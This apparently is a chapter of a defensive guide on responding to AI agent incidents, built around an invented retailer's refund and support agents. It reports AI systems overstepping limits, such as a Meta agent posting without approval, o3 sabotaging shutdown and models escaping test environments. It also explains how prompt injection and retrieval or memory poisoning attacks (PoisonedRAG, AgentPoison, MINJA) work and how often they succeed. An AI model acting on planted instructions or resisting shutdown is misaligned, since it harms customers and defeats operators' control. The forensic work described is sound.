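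Severity also depends on how many people are affected and who they are. Microsoft points out that inaccurate medical information is more serious than inaccurate trivia, even if the model is equally wrong in both cases. Its readiness pattern recommends weighting severity by the system's field, the population affected and the type of content, as well as the number of records. Forty wrong doses from a pharmacy's agent would be critical even if it had no access to other patients, while forty wrong refunds would only be a nuisance to a furniture company. Microsoft concludes that a severity framework can guide judgement but can't replace it. That is fair, although a team that has agreed in advance on what counts as critical will have less to argue about during an incident.

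### Scoring the refund agent three times

One way to combine OWASP's scoring with the advice from Meghnagi and colleagues is to score each OWASP dimension twice, first for what has happened and then for the worst outcome that the evidence does not yet rule out. The highest of the worst-outcome scores becomes the rating. This rule is only an illustration. Meghnagi and colleagues have not published it in this form, and nobody has tested it.

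Suppose the retailer scores financial losses of at least $1,000 as 2, at least $50,000 as 3 and at least $1 million as 4. In the table, the first column of scores covers what the team knows has happened by 10 a.m. The other three cover the worst outcome still possible at each stage.

| Dimension | Known at 10:00 | Discovery, 10:00 | Reach bounded, 11:30 | Closure, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
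| Functionality | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Data | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Availability | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reputation and finance | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Remediation effort | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Overall | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

When the overpayments are discovered, nobody knows why the agent is making them, whether an outsider is directing it, or how many more it will make. The incident is rated 4 because the agent can still pay any customer. A rating based only on completed actions would be 2, and the clerk's report might wait until the afternoon. The engineer withdraws the agent's permission to make payments at 10:08, within OWASP's 15-minute deadline.

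To establish the limits of the agent's reach, the team has to show that no more money can leave and that none has left unnoticed. The engineer revokes the agent's payment credential, in case someone has copied it, and confirms that a test payment fails. The payment company's records, which the agent can't edit, show the 40 wrong refunds and no others. By 11:30 the worst remaining financial outcome is close to the loss the clerk found, so its score falls from 4 to 2.

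The data score stays at 3 because the agent could read the order histories of all 60,000 customers, and removing its payment tool doesn't show what it has already read. The team can determine that only from the log of the agent's tool calls. In this example, the log shows that the agent opened only the orders it was handling and sent nothing to an outside address, so the team can close the incident at 2. The log matters because a read may leave no other record, whereas a payment almost always leaves one with another company. If the retailer had never logged what the agent read, it would have no basis for lowering the score and would have to close the incident at 3.

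The gap between the known score and the worst possible score is how much the investigation could still change the result. At discovery, the known score is 2 and the worst possible score is 4. By closure, they are equal. The gap can also close because the known score rises. If the payment company's records had shown 4,000 wrong refunds, the known loss would have been $480,000 and the financial score could not have fallen below 3.

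The retailer should record the peak rating along with the final one. A rating of 2 fairly describes the loss, but the review afterwards has to address why one agent had access to $30 million, as it did every day before the fault. The final rating also doesn't determine whether the retailer must notify anyone, because notification laws have their own thresholds.

### If everything is critical

One objection to rating by reach is that almost any alert about almost any agent could start at 4, because companies give agents broad permissions to make them useful. Staff who respond to a critical incident every day will soon stop hurrying, and the rating will no longer help them choose between incidents.

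The usual advice is to start with a high severity level and lower it if the evidence allows. PagerDuty tells responders who are unsure between two levels to use the higher one and leave the argument for the review. Its *Incident Severity Classification* adds that briefly mobilising too many people is far less risky than responding slowly to a critical incident. Microsoft similarly holds that unnecessary escalation does little harm. Neither company supports this with figures, and PagerDuty sells escalation software.

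Whether the reply works depends on how much staff time a false alarm takes. Suppose the refund agent sets off ten alerts a week and nearly all are harmless. If each alert occupies four people for 90 minutes, the retailer loses 60 hours of work a week, which is more than one full-time job. If one engineer withdraws the payment tool and spends 15 minutes checking the payment company's records for each alert, the total is 2.5 hours. Starting with a high rating is practical when the first response to a 4 is small and quick, and when the wider team joins only if the engineer can't lower the rating.

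The downgrade needs strong evidence, such as a failed test payment or records that the agent can't alter. A quiet half hour is weak evidence, for the reasons that applied to the forum post, and the agent's own account of its actions is weaker still. PagerDuty gives a crashed database in a development environment as an example of a technically severe incident with low priority. An incident involving an agent in a test environment can be given low priority for the same reason only if that environment can't reach anything real. Developers can be wrong about that, as the models that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 show.

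Another answer is to measure the agent's reach over the time it could run before someone stopped it, counting from when the fault begins rather than when the alert arrives. If the refund agent can make a payment every two seconds, it can pay out at most $15,000 a minute. It could lose $225,000 if it is stopped after 15 minutes and $900,000 if it is stopped after an hour. Paying out the full $30 million would take more than 33 hours, roughly from Saturday morning to Sunday evening. The theoretical maximum is therefore a serious possibility if nobody watches the agent at weekends, but a remote one otherwise.

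If most alerts still start at 4, the rating is accurate and the permissions are too broad. A $20,000 daily limit at the payment company would cut the most the agent could lose in a day from millions of dollars to an amount the retailer scores as 2. Letting the agent refund only the order under discussion would cut the most it could refund in a single session to $500. Either change would reduce false alarms more than a less cautious scoring rule would. However, a low limit will sometimes block legitimate refunds, for instance after a real delivery failure that affects hundreds of customers at once.

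### Meta's Sev 1

In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta caused a security incident that the company reportedly classified as Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, even though any known damage was far less serious. The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, reported that one employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum and an engineer had asked an agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, a second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours employees without authorisation could access systems containing sensitive company and user data.

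A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident to The Information and said that no user data was mishandled. The Decoder also reports that Meta found no evidence of anyone exploiting the access. The SEV-1 rating comes from press accounts, which don't explain how Meta reached it. Completed harm alone is hard to see as the reason, and giving the wrong people access to sensitive data for two hours seems to have been enough. This isn't specific to AI, since PagerDuty's sample definitions also rate a vulnerability that exposes customer data as SEV-1. However, SEV-1 is PagerDuty's highest level and Meta's second-highest, so two companies working on the same incident should compare their definitions before comparing severity numbers.

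The case also shows how a team can underestimate an agent's reach. On these accounts, the agent's own unauthorised action was a forum post. Someone who listed only its tools might have concluded that it could do no worse than embarrass the engineer. The damage came through a colleague who trusted the post and had their own permissions. The team would have found this risk by asking Meghnagi and colleagues' question about who or what relies on an agent's output, provided that they considered people as well as software. The refund agent could do the same kind of harm by telling a clerk that a customer qualifies for a $5,000 refund, ten times what the agent can pay by itself.

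### The loss-of-control levels

All of these schemes assume that the operator can still intervene. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), of the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, propose a scale for situations when the operator may no longer be able to. *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results.

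The method comes from intelligence agencies, which watch for signs of an approaching threat. An indicator is a type of behaviour that would be worrying, and an indication is documented evidence of it. The seven indicators are scheming (secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate), manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation) and gradual drift in behaviour. The scale has six levels, although the text refers to five.

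| Level | Label | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1 | Low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in production, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | High | A consistent pattern across deployments, two or more indicators in one system, or growing frequency or sophistication |
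| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale, or a system has pursued misaligned goals with effects spreading through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

This scale draws on the UK's terrorism threat levels and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases. Like them, it suits describing a general state of danger better than running the response to one incident. The refund agent could be critical on OWASP's scale and remain at Level 0 here, because it made mistakes with money but stopped when the engineer withdrew its tool. Conversely, evidence confined to a laboratory is Level 1 here, though a company's severity matrix might not cover it at all. Tkeshelashvili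 and colleagues cite such evidence from Palisade Research, in whose trials OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

The boundaries between levels are imprecise. The criteria for Level 4 are listed with a final "and/or", so it isn't clear whether three indicators in a single case are enough without widespread incidents or measurable harm. This affects real ratings. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology placed the incidents disclosed that summer at Level 2, although it found three indicators together in one of them. The term "loss of control" is also unsettled. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) observes that policymakers have to act without a shared, usable understanding of what it means.

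A response team can still use the indicators without assigning a level. The refund agent's rating fell because the engineer withdrew a tool and the agent could no longer make payments. If the logs had shown the agent looking for another credential or hiding payments from the clerk, disabling the tool would have been poor evidence that its reach was limited. The rating should then have stayed at 4 until the team had cut off the agent's access at the payment company and the network, and confirmed this in records the agent couldn't control.

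## How responders establish which model, data and tools were involved

Responders could lower the refund agent's severity rating to 2 because a log showed which orders the agent had opened, but investigators often start with much less. After the furniture retailer's weekend incident, the team had a customer's complaint about a missing password-reset email and a database entry showing that the support assistant had changed that customer's address at 22:14 on Saturday. To explain the change, the team had to find the session that produced it, then recover what the model had read and done.

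### From one address change to a full account

An investigator can work outwards from the database entry in six steps:

1. Session and identity: match the time and customer number to a session, and find out who was writing to the assistant and which account it acted under.
2. Model version and system prompt: establish which ones were in use at 22:14, since either may have changed by Monday.
3. Retrieved documents: recover them as they stood when the assistant read them.
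4. Memory: list the notes the assistant loaded and any it saved.
5. Tool calls: collect the arguments and results, including calls that failed.
6. Receiving systems: check the database's and mail server's own logs, which record what really changed or left the company.

In the second step, a company that uses a provider's model may learn only a version name, because the provider holds the other details. The third step covers anything the model read, not just documents. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a calendar invitation containing hostile instructions, which Google's Gemini read while answering innocuous questions.

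The Coalition for Secure AI lists the fields that a log needs to support this work.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| timestamp | When did each step happen, and in what order? |
| identity | Which person or machine account acted? |
| trace_id/session_id | Which entries in different systems belong to the same task? |
| model_name/version | Which model ran, and had the company approved it? |
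| prompt_text | What did the model receive? |
| retrieved_docs | Which documents did the system fetch? |
| completion_text | What did the model produce? |
| tool_calls | Which outside software did the agent use? |
| token_usage | Was the amount of text unusual, as in bulk copying? |
| latency_ms | Did responses suddenly become slower or faster? |
| confidence_score | How certain was the model of its output? |
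| drift_metrics | Have inputs or outputs shifted over time? |

The last four fields help a team notice a problem but rarely explain a particular action. Confidence scores are especially hard to interpret because the Coalition treats both very low and unusually high scores as possible signs of an attack. The list has no separate field for memory, so the retailer should add one for notes read and written. It should also record the version of the system prompt and of each retrieved document.

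### Reading a trace

A trace is a linked record of one task's prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and outputs. An invented one for Saturday's session might look like this:

| Line | Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22:14:03 | Request | Customer 20418 asks which legs fit a sofa |
| 2 | 22:14:04 | Model call | Model version 4.1, system prompt 12, no memory notes loaded |
| 3 | 22:14:05 | Retrieval | Help article H-88; forum post F-3092, version 2 |
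| 4 | 22:14:09 | Tool call | Change contact address of customer 20418 to an address at an outside domain |
| 5 | 22:14:10 | Tool result | Database accepts change 77123 |
| 6 | 22:14:12 | Output | Reply naming the right sofa legs |

The customer never mentioned an address, so line 4 did not come from the request. Line 2 rules out memory as the source. The team searches the saved system prompt, the customer's email and both retrieved documents for the outside domain, and finds it only in version 2 of the forum post. A model is very unlikely to have invented the same domain by chance. The version number matters because the attacker may have edited the post since. Nobody complained that night because the customer got a correct answer about sofa legs (line 6).

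The trace has no line for saving a note to memory. That shows the assistant saved nothing only if the system logs such events.

Contradictions like the one between lines 1 and 4 are common. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, read the full records of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. These were ordinary task failures rather than attacks, but the finding suggests that it is useful for investigators to look for the first action that doesn't fit the request.

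Classifying each action by its origin also helps. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the open-source agent OpenClaw, sorts actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent started on its own, and those whose origin investigators can't determine. Line 4 fits none of these well because a stranger instructed it, so investigators of prompt injection need a fifth category for actions instructed by outside content.

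A trace normally records an agent's actions but not the program code behind them. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an analyst investigating a research assistant, GPT-Researcher, that had produced a false report. Using the log, the analyst could rule out manipulated web pages and fabrication by the model, which left a poisoned knowledge base as the cause. But the log didn't show which function call had brought in the bad content. It eliminated only 377 of the 1,895 candidate calls in the source code, and checking the other 1,518 by hand would have taken hours.

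Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that groups code by the kind of information source it handles, so an analyst can ask only about calls that read from the knowledge base. Origin led to the right call in all eight attack incidents they tested, across five applications. It doesn't cover agents whose model decides at runtime what to do next, which are often the hardest to reconstruct. Developers of any agent can still use an easier remedy suggested by the study, which is to log the arguments of every call that brings in outside content.

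### Running the session again

The Coalition for Secure AI tells organisations to keep the assistant's raw outputs, because sending it the customer's question again would prove little. The assistant's outputs vary, and its sources may have changed.

Even a saved copy of the whole system may not behave as the original did. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this by running a fixed program, rather than a language model, on simulated tasks in which tools failed at random. They saved the state at 24 points and restored it. The restored runs departed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when the tool failure rate was 5 per cent, and in 20 cases when it was 20 per cent. The saved copy had omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed. When they saved that position too, every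 restored run matched the original.

In the experiment, five restored copies always agreed with one another, even when all of them differed from the original. Several matching reruns can therefore give an investigator false confidence. The final task score was also the same in every case, so comparing only end results would have missed the differences. The experiment doesn't show how much such differences would change a language model's behaviour.

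Reruns are better suited to a controlled comparison. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that investigators can't tell from a transcript whether something caused the failure or merely happened alongside it, and that they should change one part of the agent's history and continue from the same state. The retailer could load Saturday's saved inputs into a test copy with its tools disconnected, then run it 50 times with the forum post and 50 times without. Suppose the assistant tries to change the address in nine runs with the post and none without it. If the post made no difference, the chance of all nine attempts occurring in runs with the post would be about 0.13 per cent. The comparison would show that the post can cause the change, and the trace would show that the assistant read the post seconds before making it.

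### Microsoft's investigation playbook

Few organisations have all their evidence in one trace. In June 2026 Microsoft published *See What Happened*, a playbook for investigating its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant and Azure AI services, whose records are spread over several security products. Microsoft calls the sequence scope, context and signal. Investigators first establish who used the system, when and through which service, then what the system accessed, and finally assess the alerts against those findings.

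Alerts come last because they are weak evidence on their own. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the playbook treats a "JailbreakDetected" flag as a possible sign that someone is trying to get round the model's safeguards, not as a confirmed attack. More than 50 Copilot events per user in an hour is also an outlier worth checking, but a heavy user, an automated workflow or a test could produce that many.

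When real attempts are rare, most flags can be false. If one interaction in 10,000 is a real attempt, and a detector catches 90 per cent of attempts but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else, only about 8 per cent of its flags will be real. A lack of alerts is not conclusive either. The retailer's assistant changed 41 addresses in about 60 hours, far too slowly to reach a threshold of 50 events an hour.

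Investigators following the playbook look for an alert about stolen Azure AI credentials and a request to list access keys within an hour of each other. Together, these are stronger evidence than either alone and can suggest that someone is using the stolen credentials. The company has to replace exposed credentials even if no such request appears.

The playbook also identifies agents that people can use without logging in. An investigator may never be able to link their activity to a named person, so a company should find these agents before an incident. The method requires several paid Microsoft products and high-level administrator permissions, which the on-call engineer may not have.

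### Mapping reach from permissions

Under the playbook, responders determine the blast radius from the files, emails and other resources that Copilot referred to. That list covers only what the system touched, so they have to use permissions to work out what else it could have reached.

The team starts with every credential available to the session and lists what each could read, change or send. The list must reflect the permissions in force on Saturday, because Monday's settings may already include restrictions the team added. The team then crosses off only what reliable records rule out.

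At the retailer, the assistant's database account could read all 60,000 customer records and edit any contact address. The traces contain 41 edits. If the database log also has 41 edits by that account, the team knows the full extent of the changes. If it has 44, three were made outside any recorded session, and someone may be using a stolen credential. As with the refund agent, the team can't narrow down which records the assistant read unless a log covers reads.

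### How often people and models find the cause

Researchers have measured how well language models can find the step at which a task went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the Who&When benchmark, with 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The target is the earliest decisive step:

t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t turns the failure into a success

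Three experts spent 84 hours marking the agent and step responsible for each failure, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their annotations. On the same task, language models correctly identified the agent in at most 53.5 per cent of cases and the step in at most 14.2 per cent.

Methods published in 2026 do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai et al., 2026) has a model trace how an error spreads before choosing the step to blame. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) trains a small network on a language model's internal activity as that model reads the log. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) introduces a second benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failures and complete traces that include what each agent received.

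| Study | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, automatically built systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Jin and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built system | Not reported | 33.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | Who&When, automatically built systems | Not reported | 45.4% |
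| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, full traces and re-execution | 66.7% | 33.3% |

For responders, the most useful comparison is between outputs alone and full traces, which also record what went into each step. Full traces raised accuracy in identifying the step at fault from 17 to 30 per cent, and being able to re-run the system added only three more points. Chen and colleagues also judge that nobody could reliably find the cause from outputs alone in at least 21 per cent of the original Who&When cases.

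Jin and colleagues reached a much higher score, 91.4 per cent, on a later benchmark, Who&When Pro, after training on other examples from it. Researchers made that benchmark by injecting one error into each run, so its failures may share patterns that a trained system can learn. A company investigating its first serious incident has no such training set. Without this training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna found the right step in 63.6 per cent of cases on Who&When Pro. On Who&When, it did so in only 32.0 per cent of failures from the automatically built systems and 19.0 per cent of those from the hand-built system.

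These studies didn't test the strongest models available in late 2026, which may do better. They also used failures at tasks such as answering research questions and fixing software. An attack could be easier to trace than these failures if it leaves a distinctive address in the log, or harder if the attacker has tried to hide it.

Attributing a failure is difficult partly because researchers define its cause differently. Chen and colleagues blame a checking step that misses a recoverable mistake, whereas Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest correction that would have saved the task. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) drops the assumption that there is a single right answer. The retailer's incident, like EchoLeak, had several causes, and a report that lists them all is more useful than one that chooses among them.

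### Using a language model to read the evidence

These results favour using a model to produce a shortlist. On one part of TraceElephant, the method from Jin and colleagues ranked the right step first in 36 per cent of cases and in its top five in 78 per cent. A person can check five steps in a few minutes. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) warns that as logs grow, models tend to settle on a plausible cause before exploring the evidence. The investigator should therefore ask the model for competing explanations and for the record that would rule out each one.

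Malicious instructions in the evidence can also affect an AI tool used to analyze it. The hidden paragraph in the forum post, for example, might work on the investigator's assistant as well as on the retailer's. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends considering isolated environments for such analysis. In practice, the model used to analyze the log should have no tools, outside network access or credentials.

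A commercial model may also refuse to analyse malicious content, which is why SANS asks whether a company could switch to a model it controls, such as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. It may be less capable than the best commercial models, but it keeps customers' data and the attacker's material inside the company. The team should test both models on old attack samples before an incident, because a refusal delays the work and a weak analysis can send the team after the wrong cause.

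### What the team can see and what it can control

Japan's AI Safety Institute classifies an organisation's readiness by observability, meaning how far it can see what an AI system is doing, and controllability, meaning how far it can limit the effects. Applied to the retailer, the four combinations look like this:

| | Can limit the assistant | Cannot limit the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Can see what it does | Ideal: the team finds the forum post and withdraws one tool | Limited control: the team watches addresses change but has no way to stop it |
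| Cannot see what it does | Limited observation: the team can't tell which part is at fault, so it shuts everything down | Unmanaged: the team hears from customers and can't stop the changes |

The grid shows that poor logs lead to unnecessary shutdowns as well as slow investigations. It works better for single components than for a whole system, because the retailer might log every tool call but no memory notes, and be able to block the forum but not a search service run by another company.

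The institute hopes that AI will eventually infer the causes of incidents and contain them itself. In one scenario it imagines, the AI traces a fault to mislabelled training data and restores the model before anyone intervenes. The attribution results are a reason for caution. A system that often picks the wrong step could be allowed to withdraw a tool, which a person can easily reverse, but not to delete data or retrain a model.

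A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of what a program contains, helps responders identify the parts of a system that don't change from minute to minute. A G7 cybersecurity working group has proposed a version for AI, which the institute summarises. The proposal's minimum elements cover models, learning, datasets, security and safety characteristics, system-level characteristics, performance indicators, licences and infrastructure. Cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of files, let a team check whether a component has changed since someone listed it.

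If a supplier announces that a model or dataset is compromised, the retailer could use its SBOMs to find every assistant that depends on it. The institute notes that an SBOM doesn't directly cover a system's behaviour or risks that arise while it runs, such as prompt injection. The retailer's SBOM might list the forum as a data source, but only the trace shows that the assistant read post F-3092 at 22:14.

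### Containing harm without losing the evidence

Microsoft advises containing an incident first and the Coalition for Secure AI advises copying evidence first, but the order matters only for steps that erase evidence. Microsoft has responders investigate while containment is still under way, and the Coalition also tells them to contain the incident without destroying evidence.

| Containment step | Evidence at risk | When to take it |
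|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a tool | None, if the system keeps logging attempts | Immediately |
| Hide a document from search | None, if the team keeps that version | Immediately |
| Revoke a credential | Possibly the working context of live sessions | Immediately if someone may have stolen it |
| Reset memory or purge conversations | Planted notes and signs of how they got there | After copying |
| Restart the agent or roll back the model | Working context, and perhaps access to the version involved | After copying |

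The Coalition's list of containment measures includes resetting memory and purging conversation history, so a team that follows it quickly could destroy evidence it wants to keep. If a restart is the only way to stop serious harm, the team should restart and write down what it lost. A better solution is an off switch that automatically saves the agent's memory and context, so the team doesn't have to choose between stopping the harm and keeping the evidence.

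### How much to keep

Full logs would make investigations easier, but they would also contain customers' addresses, complaints and anything else people type into a chat. If someone stole them, that would be a second incident. Microsoft points out that strong privacy defaults, such as minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs, limit the record that investigators later need. Its readiness pattern calls for deliberate trade-offs between privacy and logging, with concessions on both sides, agreed before an incident.

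TechInformed reports that audit logs for Microsoft's products record details such as the user, the time and the resources accessed, but not the full text of prompts and responses, which investigators have to retrieve through separate tools. This limits casual reading of conversations, but it slows down investigators who lack access to those tools.

Responders also need to check which records were kept and for how long. Microsoft keeps certain audit logs of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, but only after the customer has turned on a paid feature. If an attack were discovered seven months after it happened, those logs would be gone.

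The retailer could keep times, identities, document versions, tool calls and a hash of each text for a year, and the full text for 30 days under stricter access. If an old copy of the forum post turned up in month six, a matching hash would show that the assistant had read exactly that version, even though the retailer no longer had the full text. A hash can't recover deleted text, so an alert should suspend deletion for the affected sessions until the investigation closes.

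## Experiments on poisoned retrieval, and a playbook for responding to it

The trace showed that the retailer's assistant read forum post F-3092 at 22:14 on Saturday, but not why it retrieved that post out of thousands, or whether it would retrieve a copy once the team deleted the original. Both answers depend on how a retrieval system chooses documents.

### How a planted text reaches the model

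A retrieval system cuts documents into passages, often called chunks. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages about similar things get similar vectors. When a customer asks a question, the system converts the question to a vector in the same way, finds the K passages with the nearest vectors and adds those passages to the model's prompt. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) gives 3 to 5 as a common range for K.

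A usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, where q is the question's vector and d the passage's:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with the sofa-leg question at (3, 4), the forum post at (4, 3) and an article on refunds at (5, 0). The post scores 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96 and the article 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6, so the post ranks higher. Real vectors are much longer (Thornton's had 1,536 numbers), but the score reflects only the subject of a passage, not who wrote it or whether it is true.

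An attacker therefore has to influence only a handful of passages, whatever the size of the collection. According to Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) in *Who Taught the Lie?*, an attack succeeds only if the planted text ranks among the top K and pushes the model towards the attacker's answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that some attacks work only if planted texts outnumber the retrieved passages that contain the correct answer. If K is 5 and every passage contains an answer, those attacks need three planted texts. The retailer's attacker needed only one, because a hidden instruction to edit an address doesn't compete with a correct answer about sofa legs.

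### Success rates in the laboratory

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that planting five texts for each target question in a collection of millions produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer 90 per cent of the time. AgentPoison, also from 2024, planted records in an agent's long-term memory or knowledge base that the agent would retrieve when a request contained a particular trigger. Zhang and colleagues later tested a version of AgentPoison meant to make the model refuse to answer, which succeeded in 89 to 93 per cent of attempts across five collections.

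MINJA, an attack published in 2025, doesn't require direct access to the agent's memory. The Coalition for Secure AI explains that the attacker only talks to the agent, which saves faulty reasoning from the conversation and later loads it as an example when another user asks about a particular patient or product. The attack can work only where users share a memory. It is also hard to see in a log. According to *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), in attacks of this kind the surrounding software fetches the saved records itself, so the agent never makes a tool call that a log could capture.

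Success rates from early experiments overstate the danger to an ordinary deployment. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Confundo* that splitting documents into chunks can break up a planted passage, and that slightly rewording the question can halve an attack's effectiveness. *DisarmRAG* (2025) reports that average attack success fell from 82.3 to 22.3 per cent when the system prompt told the model to examine retrieved content critically. That instruction is easy to add, but more than one attempt in five still succeeded. Hu and colleagues also showed that an attack designed for realistic conditions can regain much of the lost effectiveness.

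Thornton tested attacks that require the system to retrieve two planted documents together. In a collection of 67,941 posts from a security forum, vector search retrieved both in 19 of 50 attacks. Combining vector search with ordinary keyword search reduced this to zero, although attacks aimed at both kinds of search succeeded 20 to 44 per cent of the time. In a sample of Wikipedia articles, the combined search retrieved both documents in all 25 attacks. The planted documents also appeared in response to harmless questions, which would make them easier to notice. The retailer shouldn't expect much from combined search, since its forum post was about sofa legs and would match on keywords too.

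Results also vary widely by model. Thornton placed the planted documents directly in the prompts of five models and counted how often the output contained usable attack instructions. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, ran five attacks on two collections and counted how often the answer matched a planted falsehood.

| Study | Model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Thornton | Llama 4 | 93.3% |
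| Thornton | GPT-5.3 | 46.7% |
| Cui and Liu | Four small open-weight models | 40–95% |
| Cui and Liu | GPT-4o mini | 32–57% |
| Cui and Liu | GPT-5 mini | 3–10% |

Thornton ran only 15 scenarios per model, so the figure for GPT-5.3 represents 7 out of 15, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 70 per cent. GPT-5 mini had a low rate, but it declined to answer in 88 to 97 per cent of cases. Customers would usually have got no answer instead of a false one, which may be all that an attacker wants. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026.

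### Finding the planted texts after a bad answer

The responder starts with a question and a wrong answer, and has to find the texts that caused it. Looking for odd wording is unreliable. A common filter measures perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a text. In one collection tested by Zhang and colleagues, this filter missed every planted text. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) reports that such a filter missed only about 6 per cent of planted texts written for a medical collection, and attributes the difference to the collection and to the model that wrote the texts. A responder won't know in advance which result to expect.

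Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced RAGForensics, the first tool built for this task, in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It retrieves the top K texts for the question and has a language model judge whether each one would lead to the reported wrong answer. It removes those that would and retrieves again until it has found K harmless texts.

The same research group then built RAGOrigin, which doesn't rely on a model's verdict about each text. It ranks the collection by similarity to the question and runs the model on five texts at a time, moving down the ranking until half of the batches no longer reproduce the wrong answer. Each text *u* in those batches gets a responsibility score:

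RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) ÷ 3

ES is the text's similarity to the question, SC is how well the text helps a model predict the question, and GC is how strongly the text pushes a model towards the wrong answer. All three are standardised. RAGOrigin then sorts the scores into two groups and labels the texts in the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

| Tool and test | Planted texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
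|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics, three wrong-answer attacks | 0–3.2% | 0.4–2.7% |
| RAGForensics, four attacks that cause refusals | 54–87% | 0–4% |
| RAGOrigin, nine attacks of both kinds | 1% or less | 3% or less |

RAGForensics did badly on the second test because the planted texts contained instructions that misled the model checking them. This failure also undermines its developers' proposed method for telling an attack from an ordinary mistake, which is to remove the flagged texts, ask the question again and rule out an attack if the answer is still wrong. The refusal attacks still worked in 55 to 97 per cent of cases after RAGForensics had removed the texts it flagged, so a team using this method would have wrongly ruled out an attack most of the time.

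Examining only the retrieved texts is also a mistake. If an attacker planted eight texts and K is 5, deleting the five that were retrieved lets the other three move into the top five. A version of RAGOrigin limited to the top five missed up to 80 per cent of the planted texts in some attacks.

RAGOrigin traced each wrong answer in about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors. At a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, a few dozen candidates would produce about one false alarm, which a person can check. However, the tests assumed that an attack had taken place and that users reported errors honestly. Because RAGOrigin always divides its candidates into two groups, it will flag some texts as poisoned even if the model simply made a mistake.

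Later tools relax some of these requirements. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes TRACE, a method that needs no prior knowledge of the wrong answer, so a team could use it before anyone reports one. In the paper's comparison, TRACE was more accurate and faster than RAGForensics.

Cui and Liu's RAGCharacter looks for the exact words responsible for a wrong answer. It hides one passage at a time in the logged prompt and reruns the model to see whether the wrong answer disappears, then does the same with sentences and phrases. On one collection, 0 to 13 per cent of the characters it flagged were not responsible, compared with more than 90 per cent for tools that flag whole passages. It would be useful for a post like F-3092, which combined good advice with a hidden paragraph. The retailer should still quarantine the whole post,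 since its author can edit it again, but the team can search for the exact words elsewhere.

These tracing experiments all start with a wrong answer, so they don't cover incidents that start with a harmful tool call, like the retailer's, where the team had to search for the outside domain.

### EchoLeak and poisoned memory in real products

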